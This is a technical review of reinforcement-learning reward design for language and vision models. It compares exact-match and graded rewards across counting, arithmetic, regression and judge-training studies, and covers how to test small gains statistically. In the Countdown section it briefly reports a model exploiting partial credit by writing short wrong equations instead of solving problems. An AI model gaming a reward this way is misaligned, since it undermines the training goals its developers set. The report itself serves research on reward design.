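Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model answered 40 of 100 test problems correctly when trained with an exact-match reward and a small format bonus, and 28 when trained with a "continuous" reward. It answered 33 correctly with each of two hybrids, one that moved from the continuous reward to exact match during training and one that did the reverse.

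This is a small study, with one run per reward, 200 training steps and four sampled answers per problem. Its continuous reward also mixes closeness to the correct answer with other features, which makes the effect of closeness hard to isolate. The reward includes credit for low relative error and for the right order of magnitude, and one part gives full credit to any answer within a factor of ten. If the correct answer is 180, both 20 and 1,700 qualify. Other parts reward text that is probable under the model, longer reasoning, mathematical symbols and words that mark steps. Sahoo observed that the easier parts of the reward rose quickly during training, while correctness was hard to improve.

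Sahoo's results don't support the abstract's claim that the hybrids converge faster and make training more stable. By Sahoo's measure of stability, the continuous reward was the most stable and the hybrid that ended with exact match was the least. For cases where the reward stays at zero, Verma suggests starting with partial credit and withdrawing it later, but in Sahoo's experiments this did no better than using exact match throughout.

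*Binary Beats Tiered*, a blog post about a hobby project, describes a similar comparison with the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. GRPO with an exact-match reward raised accuracy on 660 GSM8K problems from 25.8% to 35.9%. A tiered reward, which included closeness, raised it from 25.2% to 33.2%. The final gap is 18 problems. In a later test, three runs that differed only in random seed ranged from 36.1% to 40.0%, a wider spread than the gap between the two rewards.

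The tiered reward gives up to 8 points, and a near miss in the right format can get almost 2.8. A correct answer in the wrong format gets only 3.2, so the experiment changes how much formatting matters as well as adding credit for closeness.

One result points the other way. *CADENCE* trains a small model with help from a larger one and gives wrong answers partial credit in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1 + d}$$

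where $d$ is the relative error. Its full method beat the strongest baseline, which used a 0/1 reward, by 4.4 percentage points on GSM8K, averaged over five seeds. But the baseline also lacked several other parts of the method, so the gain doesn't measure the value of partial credit. The formula is very lenient too: in the wool problem, an answer of 0 kg would still get half of the maximum partial credit.

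### Counting letters and words

Partial credit did better in a larger experiment on tasks where a near miss has more in common with the right answer. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of ten text-handling tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. Five tasks, such as counting how often a word occurs or writing a sentence with exactly 37 words, test awareness of whole words or characters. The other five, such as counting the letters in a word, concern the structure inside a word or character.

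They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic examples, using either a 0/1 reward or partial credit. For counts, the partial-credit reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^2}$$

so an answer off by one earns 0.5 and an answer off by two earns 0.2. For sentences of a given length, the reward is 1 minus the relative error in length. Some tasks, such as sorting sentences by length, have a 0/1 reward in both versions.

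The test gives no credit for near misses, so these scores measure correct answers:

| Training | Word and character awareness | Structure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| GRPO, 0/1 reward | 17.4% | 14.8% | 16.1% |
| GRPO, partial credit | 25.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% |

Almost 90% of partial credit's advantage over the 0/1 reward comes from the awareness tasks. With partial credit, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 49.9% on counting occurrences and from 4.9% to 27.2% on the tasks about sentence length. Zhao and colleagues don't list the 0/1 reward's scores for individual tasks, but even if that reward brought no gain on the other three awareness tasks, counting occurrences and sentence length would account for about three quarters of the advantage.

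This is the clearest case on text tasks of partial credit making exactly right answers more common, although each reward was tested in only one training run. It also fits the idea that near misses help when they share most of their steps with a correct answer. A model that misses one occurrence of a word has still found all the others, and a 36-word sentence is only one word short of the target.

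Partial credit did not improve accuracy on another awareness task, in which the model must shuffle a list of words so that no word stays next to either of its original neighbours. Accuracy was 0.17% both before and after training with partial credit. The reward falls as the share of original neighbours left together rises, so a list of 100 words with two such pairs earns 0.98 but still fails the test. The geometry study with PyGeoX had a similar plateau, where a nearly correct figure earned most of the reward.

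### The Countdown game

In Countdown, a player combines given integers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. A student course project trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on this game with two rewards. Both gave 1 for an equation that hit the target. The baseline gave 0.1 for any other valid equation, while the graded version added a small bonus for closeness:

$$r = 0.1 + \frac{0.08}{1 + e}$$

Here $e$ is the distance between the equation's result and the target. With earlier versions of the graded reward, the model wrote short, incorrect equations to collect partial credit instead of solving the problem. To prevent this, the student kept the reward for every wrong equation well below the reward for a correct one.

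The graded reward raised accuracy on the first attempt from 41.2% to 50.4%. But with 16 attempts per problem, the baseline solved 63.6% of problems at least once, while the model trained with the graded reward solved 62.0%. That model began its solutions in nearly the same way every time, so when its usual approach failed, further attempts failed too.

The first-attempt gain is surprisingly large for such a small bonus. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other three in its group and doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation. In a group where the others miss by a lot, an equation that misses by one has an advantage of about 0.04. If that equation were correct, its advantage would be about 0.9. Each reward was used in only one run, so some of the gain could be variation between runs.

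### Grading by the model's own probabilities

A reward can be graded without using distance at all. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score an answer by how strongly the model associates it with the reference answer. The model first samples several written solutions to a question. For each solution $s_j$, the method computes the probability $\pi(a \mid s_j)$ that the model would end with the sampled answer $a$, and the probability $\pi(a^* \mid s_j)$ that it would end with the reference answer $a^*$. The reward for $a$ is a weighted average:

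$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j)\,\pi(a^* \mid s_j)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j)}$$

Suppose the reference answer is 14 and the model has written two solutions. After the first, it would answer 14 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1. After the second, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The average reward is then (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 1.1, or 0.77, for the answer 14 and (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.9, or 0.28, for the answer 13.

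Xiao and colleagues give a real example in which the correct answer is also 14. The answer 14 earned a reward of 0.752, 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned 0.00004. They attribute the reward for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the reward formula doesn't include the distance between answers. The answer 13 earns credit because the model also assigns a high probability to 14 after the solutions that lead to 13. If the model often did the same after solutions that lead to 94, 94 could earn more than 13.

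The average of this reward provably equals the probability of an exactly correct answer. In the two-solution example, both are 0.55. The updates still differ from those of exact match, because training treats each reward as a fixed number even though it depends on the model. The reward can also give a signal when no sampled answer is correct, as long as the model assigns the reference answer some probability.

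Xiao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on either 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics or 7,500 mathematics problems. The strictest baseline rewards an answer only if its text matches the reference exactly. A rule-based checker also accepts other ways of writing the same answer, such as an equivalent mathematical expression. The table gives average accuracy over six tests, four of them in mathematics.

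| Training data and model size | Identical text | Rule-based checker | Conditional expectation | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 4 billion parameters | 46.5% | 47.6% | 48.7% | 49.0% |
| General, 8 billion parameters | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 40.5% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 48.2% |
| Mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 44.7% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 51.4% |

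Conditional expectation beat the identical-text reward in every setting and on every test. But after training on mathematics, it only tied with the rule-based checker, which is closer to an exact-match reward on numbers. Most of its lead over the identical-text reward in mathematics probably comes from accepting correct answers written in a different form, since training with a 0/1 checker that also accepts them improves results just as much.

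The method's advantage over the rule-based checker was 0.6 to 1.1 points after training on general questions, where many answers are phrases that are hard to check with rules. With 16 solutions per question, training took 67 hours, compared with 55 hours for the checker.

### Regression with numbers written as tokens

In regression, the goal is a prediction close to the target, so the objection about faulty reasoning mostly doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues' method, GenRe², trains a model that writes its prediction one token at a time. In their main experiments, the model scales the target and writes it as eight binary digits, so an error in the first digit is 128 times as large as one in the last.

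Cross-entropy, the standard loss in supervised fine-tuning, doesn't take this difference into account. GenRe² adds a second stage of training:

1. The model learns to predict the correct digits with cross-entropy.
2. For each input, it samples 16 complete sequences of digits.
3. A program converts each sequence back into a number and computes the negative squared error, on a standardised scale.
4. GRPO or ReMax makes the sequences with higher rewards more likely. ReMax compares each reward with that of the model's greedy answer.

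Chen and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the 100 tabular datasets and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives R², where 1 is a perfect score.

| Second stage of training | R², median of samples | R², mean of samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.612 | 0.637 |
| Number Token Loss, better version | 0.613 | 0.639 |
| DIST² Loss | 0.610 | 0.468 |
| GenRe² with GRPO | 0.625 | 0.632 |
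| GenRe² with ReMax | 0.646 | 0.651 |

The two token-level losses barely helped, and DIST² made results much worse when the prediction was the mean. ReMax improved R² with both the mean and the median. GRPO improved it only with the median and was slightly worse than the starting model with the mean. GRPO's results worsened as the digit base rose from 2 to 10, eventually falling below the starting model's.

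The comparison also includes two regression heads, which predict a value without writing out digits. The pointwise head, which outputs one number, reached an R² of 0.571. The Riemann head, which assigns probabilities to a series of ranges, reached 0.617. ReMax with the median also had the lowest RMSE, at 0.519, compared with 0.556 for the pointwise head and 0.544 for the Riemann head.

A second experiment started from a pretrained model that reads program code. For the memory use of Python programs, ReMax raised R² from 0.009 to 0.083 and the rank correlation, which measures how well the predictions order the programs, from 0.935 to 0.967. For the running time of graphics-card programs, R² stayed at about zero while the rank correlation rose from 0.536 to 0.598. The reward here used values that Chen and colleagues had rescaled by rank, so it makes sense that training improved the order more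 than the predicted amounts.

On running times, further training with token-level losses raised RMSE from 1.1 to 16 with cross-entropy and to 560 with DIST². The model writes numbers with separate tokens for the exponent, so one wrong token can multiply the prediction by ten or more. A reward computed on the whole number penalises such an error heavily, although in this experiment a cap limited the penalty.

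These results are good evidence for scoring the complete number instead of each token. They don't show that a graded reward is better than exact match, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a model with an exact-match or tolerance reward. The source of the gain is harder to isolate in the version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, because that version combines reinforcement learning with distillation, in which the model also receives detailed corrections on its own outputs.

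### A narrower range of predictions

On most of the 100 datasets, the model's samples moved closer to the true value on average as GenRe² narrowed their spread.

Chen and colleagues then measured the error of whichever of $k$ samples was closest to the true value. The trained model was better with one sample, but the starting model overtook it as $k$ grew. A wider spread of samples makes it more likely that at least one is close to the true value.

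This doesn't necessarily mean that the starting model was better at estimating the answer. If the true value is 40, a model that guesses every whole number from 1 to 100 will eventually guess 40, while one that always answers 39 never will. But the second model is far more useful when nobody knows the true value, because nobody can then pick out the first model's best guess. The loss of spread still matters for uncertainty estimates, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a model whose samples nearly all agree can look more certain than it should.

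### Models that score other models' answers

Developers often use language models as judges that score other models' answers, for example from 1 to 5. In the REAL experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the simplest graded reward did no better than exact match on this task, even though the task seems ideal for one. If the correct score is 5, a score of 4 is clearly better than 1.

The judge first writes its reasoning and then gives a score. REAL grades the expected score $\hat{y}$, the probability-weighted average of the digits, instead of the single digit that the model would write. If $y^*$ is the correct score, the reward is

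$$r = -(\hat{y} - y^*)^2 + \lambda \log \pi(y^*)$$

The first term grades how close the answer is to the exact score. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$ (normally 1), rewards the probability $\pi(y^*)$ that the model gives to the exact score.

Suppose the correct score is 5. After one piece of reasoning, the model gives 5 a probability of 0.9, and after another it gives 5 a probability of 0.8, with the rest on 4 in both cases. The most probable digit is 5 both times, so a reward based on exact match or on that digit's squared error is the same for both. The expected scores are 4.9 and 4.8, with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.04, so REAL reinforces the first piece of reasoning more.

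Because the reward depends directly on the model's own probabilities, training can follow the reward's gradient to adjust the score itself, in addition to reinforcing better reasoning. Like the gradient of an ordinary regression loss, this gradient indicates whether the expected score is too high or too low. A fixed reward does not provide this information.

Zhang and colleagues trained judges on about 100,000 scored examples and tested them on four benchmarks. The table gives the judges' average Pearson correlation with the reference scores, multiplied by 100. This correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that is always one point too strict can still get 100.

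| Training | Mistral2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TRACT, supervised fine-tuning with a squared-error loss | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match | 64.1 | 63.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared error of the digit | 63.4 | not tested |
| REAL | 67.9 | 67.0 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result of the digit-based reward to the strength of the starting model. Many of the scores it sampled were already correct, and every correct score earns the same reward under either rule. A reward based on the full set of probabilities still distinguishes between correct answers.

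Adjusting the score directly contributed little. Without that adjustment, REAL's correlation on Mistral2-7B was 67.3, so nearly all of the gain came from using the finer reward to choose between pieces of reasoning. When the exact-score term was removed instead, the correlation was 66.0. That term therefore accounts for about half of REAL's lead over exact match, which makes REAL similar to a composite reward.

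The improvement came entirely from three benchmarks that differ from the training data, where REAL led exact match by more than 5 points on average with either model. On the fourth benchmark, the official test set for the training data, exact match led by 0.5 points with Mistral2-7B and 2.0 with Qwen3-8B. The comparison also doesn't include the share of scores that were exactly right, and a higher correlation may not mean more exact scores.

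Zhang and colleagues also varied which groups of eight answers they used for training. Using every group gave a correlation of 65.5. Dropping only the groups with no correct score gave 65.6, and dropping only those in which every score was correct gave 65.3. Dropping both kinds raised it to 67.2. In this experiment, the signal that a graded reward provides in all-wrong groups brought no measurable benefit.

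## Why does reinforcement learning often add little, whichever reward is used?

In many of these experiments, switching between an exact-match and a graded reward changed the result by only a point or two. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it sometimes added no more than that. A graded reward can help with some of the causes, but others lie in the model, the images or the labels.

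### Finding the same answers more often

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable on questions that it already answers correctly some of the time. Suppose a model counts the sheep in 100 photographs. It is right nine times out of ten on 30 of them, three times out of ten on another 20, and never on the remaining 50, so its exact accuracy is 33%. If training makes it perfectly reliable on the photographs it sometimes gets right, but teaches it nothing else, its accuracy rises only to 50%.

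The starting model's pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, shows this ceiling before training. In the example, pass@k is 33% for $k = 1$ and 48.8% for $k = 8$, and it approaches 50% as $k$ grows.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to question whether reinforcement learning adds any new ability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with an exact-match reward on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

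| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model solved far more problems on the first attempt but fewer in 256. Five other algorithms gave similar results, with pass@1 between 23.8% and 28.1% and pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same pattern after training on geometry problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that training helps a model find solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones.

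The ceiling doesn't explain why these gains stopped where they did, because after 450 steps GRPO had achieved less than a third of the improvement that perfect reliability would bring. The model's accuracy rose from about 10% on both the training and test problems to 42.5% on the training problems but only 28.3% on the test problems, so much of the reliability it gained was specific to the problems it had practised.

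When an estimate is uncertain, pass@k can also greatly overstate the ceiling on exact accuracy. On the foggy photographs with 10, 12 or 20 sheep, a model that samples in line with its uncertainty has a pass@16 of 99.7% because it guesses among only three candidates. Its exact accuracy is 34.5%, and always giving the most probable count would raise that to 40%, the highest it can reach with any reward.

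### The dispute over new abilities

Later studies reach different conclusions about whether the starting model's ceiling is fixed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving others, so the total number solved didn't reflect the progress. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's, while training on easier problems could lower it.

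Better reliability at each step can also look like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of solving a problem shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a model has to register each of 60 sheep in a photograph correctly. If it succeeds with each sheep 90% of the time, the whole count is right 0.2% of the time, but at 98% per sheep, it is right 30% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, yet it has gone from almost never getting a correct count in eight attempts to usually getting at least one.

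*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) studies a simplified model in which training shifts probability among strategies that many questions share. It proves that once the strategies specialise, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some question. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds losses mainly on questions where correct answers are rare, because small groups of sampled answers often contain none.

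*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a related reason for the ceiling. If none of the model's sampled answers to a problem is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. This argument applies to exact match, but a graded reward still gives a signal on such problems. It can therefore reduce this limitation, provided that near misses share most of their steps with correct answers.

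### How much of a gain is new?

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) divides the gain in pass@1 into parts. It compares 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they started from. The training rewarded only correct final answers, and every starting model already wrote long reasoning. Each model answered each problem eight times under a length limit, and replies over the limit scored zero.

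Accuracy is the share of replies that finish within the limit, multiplied by the share of finished replies that are right. Suppose training raises the first share from 80% to 90% and the second from 50% to 60%. Accuracy then rises from 40% to 54%. The increase in the share of replies that finish accounts for 6 points (10% × 60%), and the increase in the share of finished replies that are right accounts for 8 points (80% × 10%).

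Yang also separates out "reach", the gain on problems that the starting model finished in all eight attempts but got wrong every time. Some of these failures are bad luck, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. To correct for this, Yang subtracts the starting model's score on problems that the trained model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts.

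The table gives the average gains on 300 physics problems, in percentage points, at the length limit that each model had in training:

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting model often ran out of space | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| 16 whose starting model nearly always finished | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| All 20 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Reach added 0.3 points on average, and at most 2.1 for any model on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and confirmed just five. In one batch of 121, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts.

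Reach is small partly because of how the study defines it. If the starting model never got a problem right but left some attempts unfinished, a gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability, not reach. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain in models whose starting version nearly always finished, and about a third in the others. Counting those gains as reach would raise the reach of ProRL v2 to 6.7 points, but no other model would exceed 2 points.

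The training data also contained little physics. On recent competition mathematics, which is closer to that data, reliability added 8.1 points in models whose starting version finished at least 90% of its replies.

In a small training experiment in the same study, repeated practice on 60 hard physics problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on them from 10% to 28%. Its results on 293 other hard problems and on the test problems did not improve.

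A model that counts objects in a few lines of text rarely reaches the length limit, so it has little to gain from learning to finish its replies. A graded reward wouldn't help a model learn to finish either, because an unfinished reply contains no number to score.

### When the error lies in seeing

If a model overlooks two sheep behind a hedge, better arithmetic won't correct its count. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the questions that a model got wrong and estimated how many of the errors could be fixed by better seeing and how many by better reasoning.

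To test seeing, a stronger model described the image in detail without knowing the question, and the original model tried again with that description. To test reasoning, the original model described the image, and the stronger model answered from the description alone. The stronger models were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table compares the results for Qwen3-VL-2B with its accuracy before and after GRPO:

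| Test | Errors fixed by better seeing | Errors fixed by better reasoning | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench (basic visual perception) | 43% | 20% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| VisNumBench (number sense in images) | 54% | 42% | 35.1% | 35.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 46% | 45% | 30.8% | 34.3% |
| MATH-Vision (mathematics with diagrams) | 22% | 43% | 13.5% | 18.1% |

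The two shares overlap, because either kind of help fixes some errors. On VisNumBench, about a quarter of the errors fall into both groups.

GRPO tended to raise scores less on benchmarks where better seeing would have fixed more errors, though there were exceptions. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-Vision from 30.3% to 37.1%, although better seeing fixed slightly more errors there than better reasoning did. On VisNumBench, it raised the same model's score from 49.7% to 52.1%.

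The diagnosis probably overstates the role of perception in counting questions. The stronger model's detailed description of a photograph may include the number of sheep, in which case that model has already done the counting. The perception test also gives each question up to four chances (two descriptions, each used in two ways), while the reasoning test gives two.

The tiny gain on VisNumBench could also be due to the training data, about 47,000 questions on mathematics, common knowledge and general images. But Vision-SR1, which adds a separate reward for perception, reached 41.1% with the same data and the smaller model. The data therefore contained something useful that GRPO alone did not extract. However, each method had only one training run, and Vision-SR1's advantage with the larger model was 1.6 points.

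### What one shared reward leaves unlearned

A vision-language model uses an image encoder to turn the picture into vectors for its language model. Designers can freeze the encoder during training. If a frozen encoder produces nearly the same vectors for 38 sheep as for 40, no reward can teach the language model to tell the two pictures apart. Unfreezing the encoder may not be enough. Yang, Chen and colleagues report full fine-tuning, yet GRPO added only 0.2 points on VisNumBench with the smaller model.

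GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so if a model misreads the number of rows and then multiplies correctly, GRPO penalises the multiplication along with the misreading.

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* that a small set of tokens closely tied to the image largely determines whether a reply is correct, while the rest of the reasoning contributes more to the update. Giving more weight to the image-related tokens, especially those where the model was uncertain, raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on geometry and logic tests by 3.67 points over GRPO.

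*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Models first copied a Sudoku grid or a graph from an image into text and then solved the puzzle, so a program could check the copying separately. The reward for a correct solution correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning, but only at 0.34 to 0.43 with correct copying. A model that copies the grid perfectly still gets no reward if it makes a mistake later.

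Wu and colleagues first tried giving the copied text more weight in the update, and accuracy on the graph task fell from 18.8% to between 13.2% and 17.8%. A separate reward for correct copying worked better, raising accuracy by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of four settings and lowering it by 1.6 points in the fourth. The original reward didn't indicate which part of the reply was right, and extra weight doesn't add that information.

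In counting, unlike Sudoku, the reasoning is often little more than addition, so the final number depends mostly on what the model perceived in the image. This may be one reason GRPO did well in several counting experiments. A graded reward reflects perception more closely, since a reply that misses two sheep scores higher than one that misses ten. But it can't restore detail the encoder has lost, and it doesn't indicate which row the model misread.

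### When supervised fine-tuning comes first

A correct label contains far more information than an exact-match score. If every count from 1 to 100 is equally likely, the label 40 carries $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. Checking one guess with an exact-match reward gives 0.08 bits on average, because the guess is almost always wrong. Checking eight different guesses gives about 0.6 bits.

A graded reward carries much more information than an exact-match reward. If the answer 38 is off by two, the true count must be 36 or 40. On average, the size of the error for that guess provides 5.9 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the true count. But GRPO uses the score only to make 38 more or less likely relative to the other answers in the group, which leaves most of that information unused.

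A model that has already learned from the labels may therefore gain little from scores on similar questions. In the circuit-board study, for example, SFT had brought the counting scores close to 100 before reinforcement learning began. Chen, Li and colleagues, who built the R1-V framework for training vision-language models, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on visual counting and geometry. They report that SFT sometimes did better on questions like those in training, while reinforcement learning carried over better to different ones. A test that closely resembles the training data can thus understate what reinforcement learning adds.

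Two results count against this explanation. In the 2025 counting study, GRPO with a graded reward beat SFT on the same images, so SFT had not achieved all of the available gain. In Wu and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, GRPO raised an SFT-trained model's accuracy from 18.4% to 50.6%. But SFT used 2,000 puzzles and GRPO used 16,000, so some of that improvement may come from the additional data.

SFT can also help where exact match gives no signal. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions raised its pass@k at every number of attempts they tested. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Before Reasoning*, made SFT examples from some of the questions that their model had failed in all eight attempts.

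### Wrong labels and ambiguous questions

Label errors can severely limit exact accuracy while barely affecting the mean absolute error. If 10% of the reference counts in a test are wrong, a model that counts perfectly scores 90% on exact accuracy. If each wrong reference is off by one, its mean absolute error is only 0.1.

Wrong labels also harm training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained on clean data kept improving and did best on all three mathematics benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, models trained on wrong labels began to collapse after 400 steps. Five refinements of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and *DAPO*, did no better than plain GRPO on the noisy data.

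A graded reward can reduce the effect of small label errors. Suppose a photograph shows 40 sheep, the label is 42, and the model answers 42, 40, 38 and 30 in four attempts. Exact match rewards only 42 and penalises the true count as heavily as 30. With 1 minus the relative error as the reward, the advantages are 0.99, 0.55, 0.11 and −1.65, so training still reinforces the true count, though it reinforces the wrong label more.

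A gross error in the label can make a graded reward worse than exact match. If a typing mistake turns the label 40 into 4, the answers 40, 38, 30 and 80 all earn nothing under exact match, and the group has no effect on the update. With the negative absolute error as the reward, the advantage of 30 is 0.88 and that of 40 is only 0.36, so the update favours an undercount over the correct answer. A graded reward with a cut-off avoids this because it also gives all four answers zero.

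Ambiguous questions limit how much reinforcement learning can help, even when every label is defensible. A graded reward can reduce the average error on these questions, but the model can't infer from it which convention the annotator followed.

Label errors and ambiguity limit the score a model can reach, but they explain a low score only if the model is near that limit. On PushupBench, Gemini 3 Flash counted almost three times as many clips correctly as the best trained model, so the trained model was still far below any such limit.

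### Gains that almost any reward brings out

Some of the improvement after reinforcement learning does not depend on which answers the reward favours. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model OLMo-2 7B on synthetic arithmetic word problems and rewarded its answers at random, whether or not they were correct. They started from versions of the model saved at different points in its original training.

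The effect depended on how much training the model had already had. A very early version gained about half a point with either correct or random rewards. A version from the end of the main training phase gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards but 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later version, which had begun training on more specialised data, gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. Four of its eight runs produced nearly all of that gain, rising from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%.

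Such large gains were unusual. Across 12 versions from the later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. With random rewards, one version's accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training contained no mathematics problems or information about correct answers, so the model must have learned to use its existing abilities better. Mao and colleagues do not identify the mechanism but suggest that the model may only have found a more reliable way to write its answers.

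Format can have a similar effect, as the format-only reward did in Zeng and colleagues' counting study. Yang examined 40 physics problems that the trained model answered correctly more often than its starting model did. On 12 of them, the two models' solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in how the checker graded it.

If most of the gain comes from a helpful habit, exact-match and graded rewards can produce similar results because both bring out that habit. Once the model has it, neither reward can improve results that way again. This explanation doesn't fit every case, since training with only a format reward made the model much worse at room measurements.

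### What the large gains have in common

Reinforcement learning does sometimes produce very large gains:

| Task and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arithmetic, OLMo-2 7B (Mao and colleagues) | 2.5% | 82.0% |
| Sudoku from images, Qwen3-VL-2B (Wu and colleagues) | 18.4% | 50.6% |
| MATH500, a mathematics test, Qwen2.5-7B (Yue and colleagues) | 34.5% | 74.4% |

All three models started well below what they could reach. On MATH-500, the starting model already solved 96.2% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Its prompt also had no worked examples, and Yue and colleagues note that such models often write badly formatted or nonsensical replies without them. By contrast, five of the starting models in Yang's study were already right on 85% to 91% of the MATH-500 solutions they finished, so they could not gain 40 points.

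In the arithmetic and Sudoku experiments, the training and test problems also came from the same generator, so whatever the model learned applied directly to the test. The same was true when Tattersall trained a model to multiply. Jiao and colleagues' large gain on indoor videos comes partly from training on similar spatial questions, and SFT alone produced more than half of it.

Long training may produce gains that short experiments miss. ProRL v2 was trained for 3,000 steps, fifty times as many as in Yang's own experiment, and it solved two of the five physics problems confirmed as newly solved. But across the 16 models with a known number of training steps, longer training was only weakly associated with solving new problems. These were all open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't set a limit on what larger and better-funded training can achieve.

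A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other. A model with a low starting score also doesn't always need partial credit. The model that rose from 2.5% to 82.0% was rewarded only for correct answers.

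## How can one tell whether a small gain is real?

In many of these experiments, models trained with different rewards score only a few points apart. In the geometry study with PyGeoX, for example, the model trained with the per-constraint composite reward solved 41 of 100 hard problems, and the one trained with the success-only reward solved 35. A gap this small may come from the reward, but also from the particular problems in the test, luck during training or the way the researchers scored the answers.

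### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. A model's score on the test then differs by chance from its score on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how large that difference typically is. If the model answers a share $s$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

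This gives a standard error of 0.049 for the solving rate of 0.41 and 0.048 for 0.35. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(0.049² + 0.048²), or about 0.07, which is larger than the gap of 0.06. A 95% confidence interval for the gap extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −0.07 to 0.19, so the composite reward could be somewhat worse than the success-only reward or much better.

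Larger gaps in the same study pass this check. The model solved 35 hard problems when trained with the success-only reward and 9 when trained with the per-constraint graded reward. That gap is almost five times its standard error.

### Testing both models on the same questions

The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from different problems. Cabral and colleagues tested every model on the same problems, so two models can be compared on just the problems where they disagree (a paired comparison). If the models disagreed on 20 problems, the composite solved 13 of them and the other model 7, and 20 flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. If the composite solved all 35 problems that the other model solved and six more, the split would be 6 to 0, and six flips give a split that uneven only 3% of the time. The solving rates don't show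 which case applies, but Cabral and colleagues have released their trained models, so others could find out.

Pairing also reduces the number of questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,V}{d^2}$$

questions, where $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. If each model gets different questions, $V$ is the sum of $s(1-s)$ for both models, about 0.48 for accuracies of 40% and 42%. If both get the same questions, $V$ is roughly the share of questions on which they disagree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to $s(1-s)$ for a single model, here 0.24. Two models trained from the same starting point may disagree less often than that.

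| Test of a gain from 40% to 42% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 9,500 |
| Same questions, models disagree on 24% | 4,700 |
| Same questions, models disagree on 10% | 2,000 |
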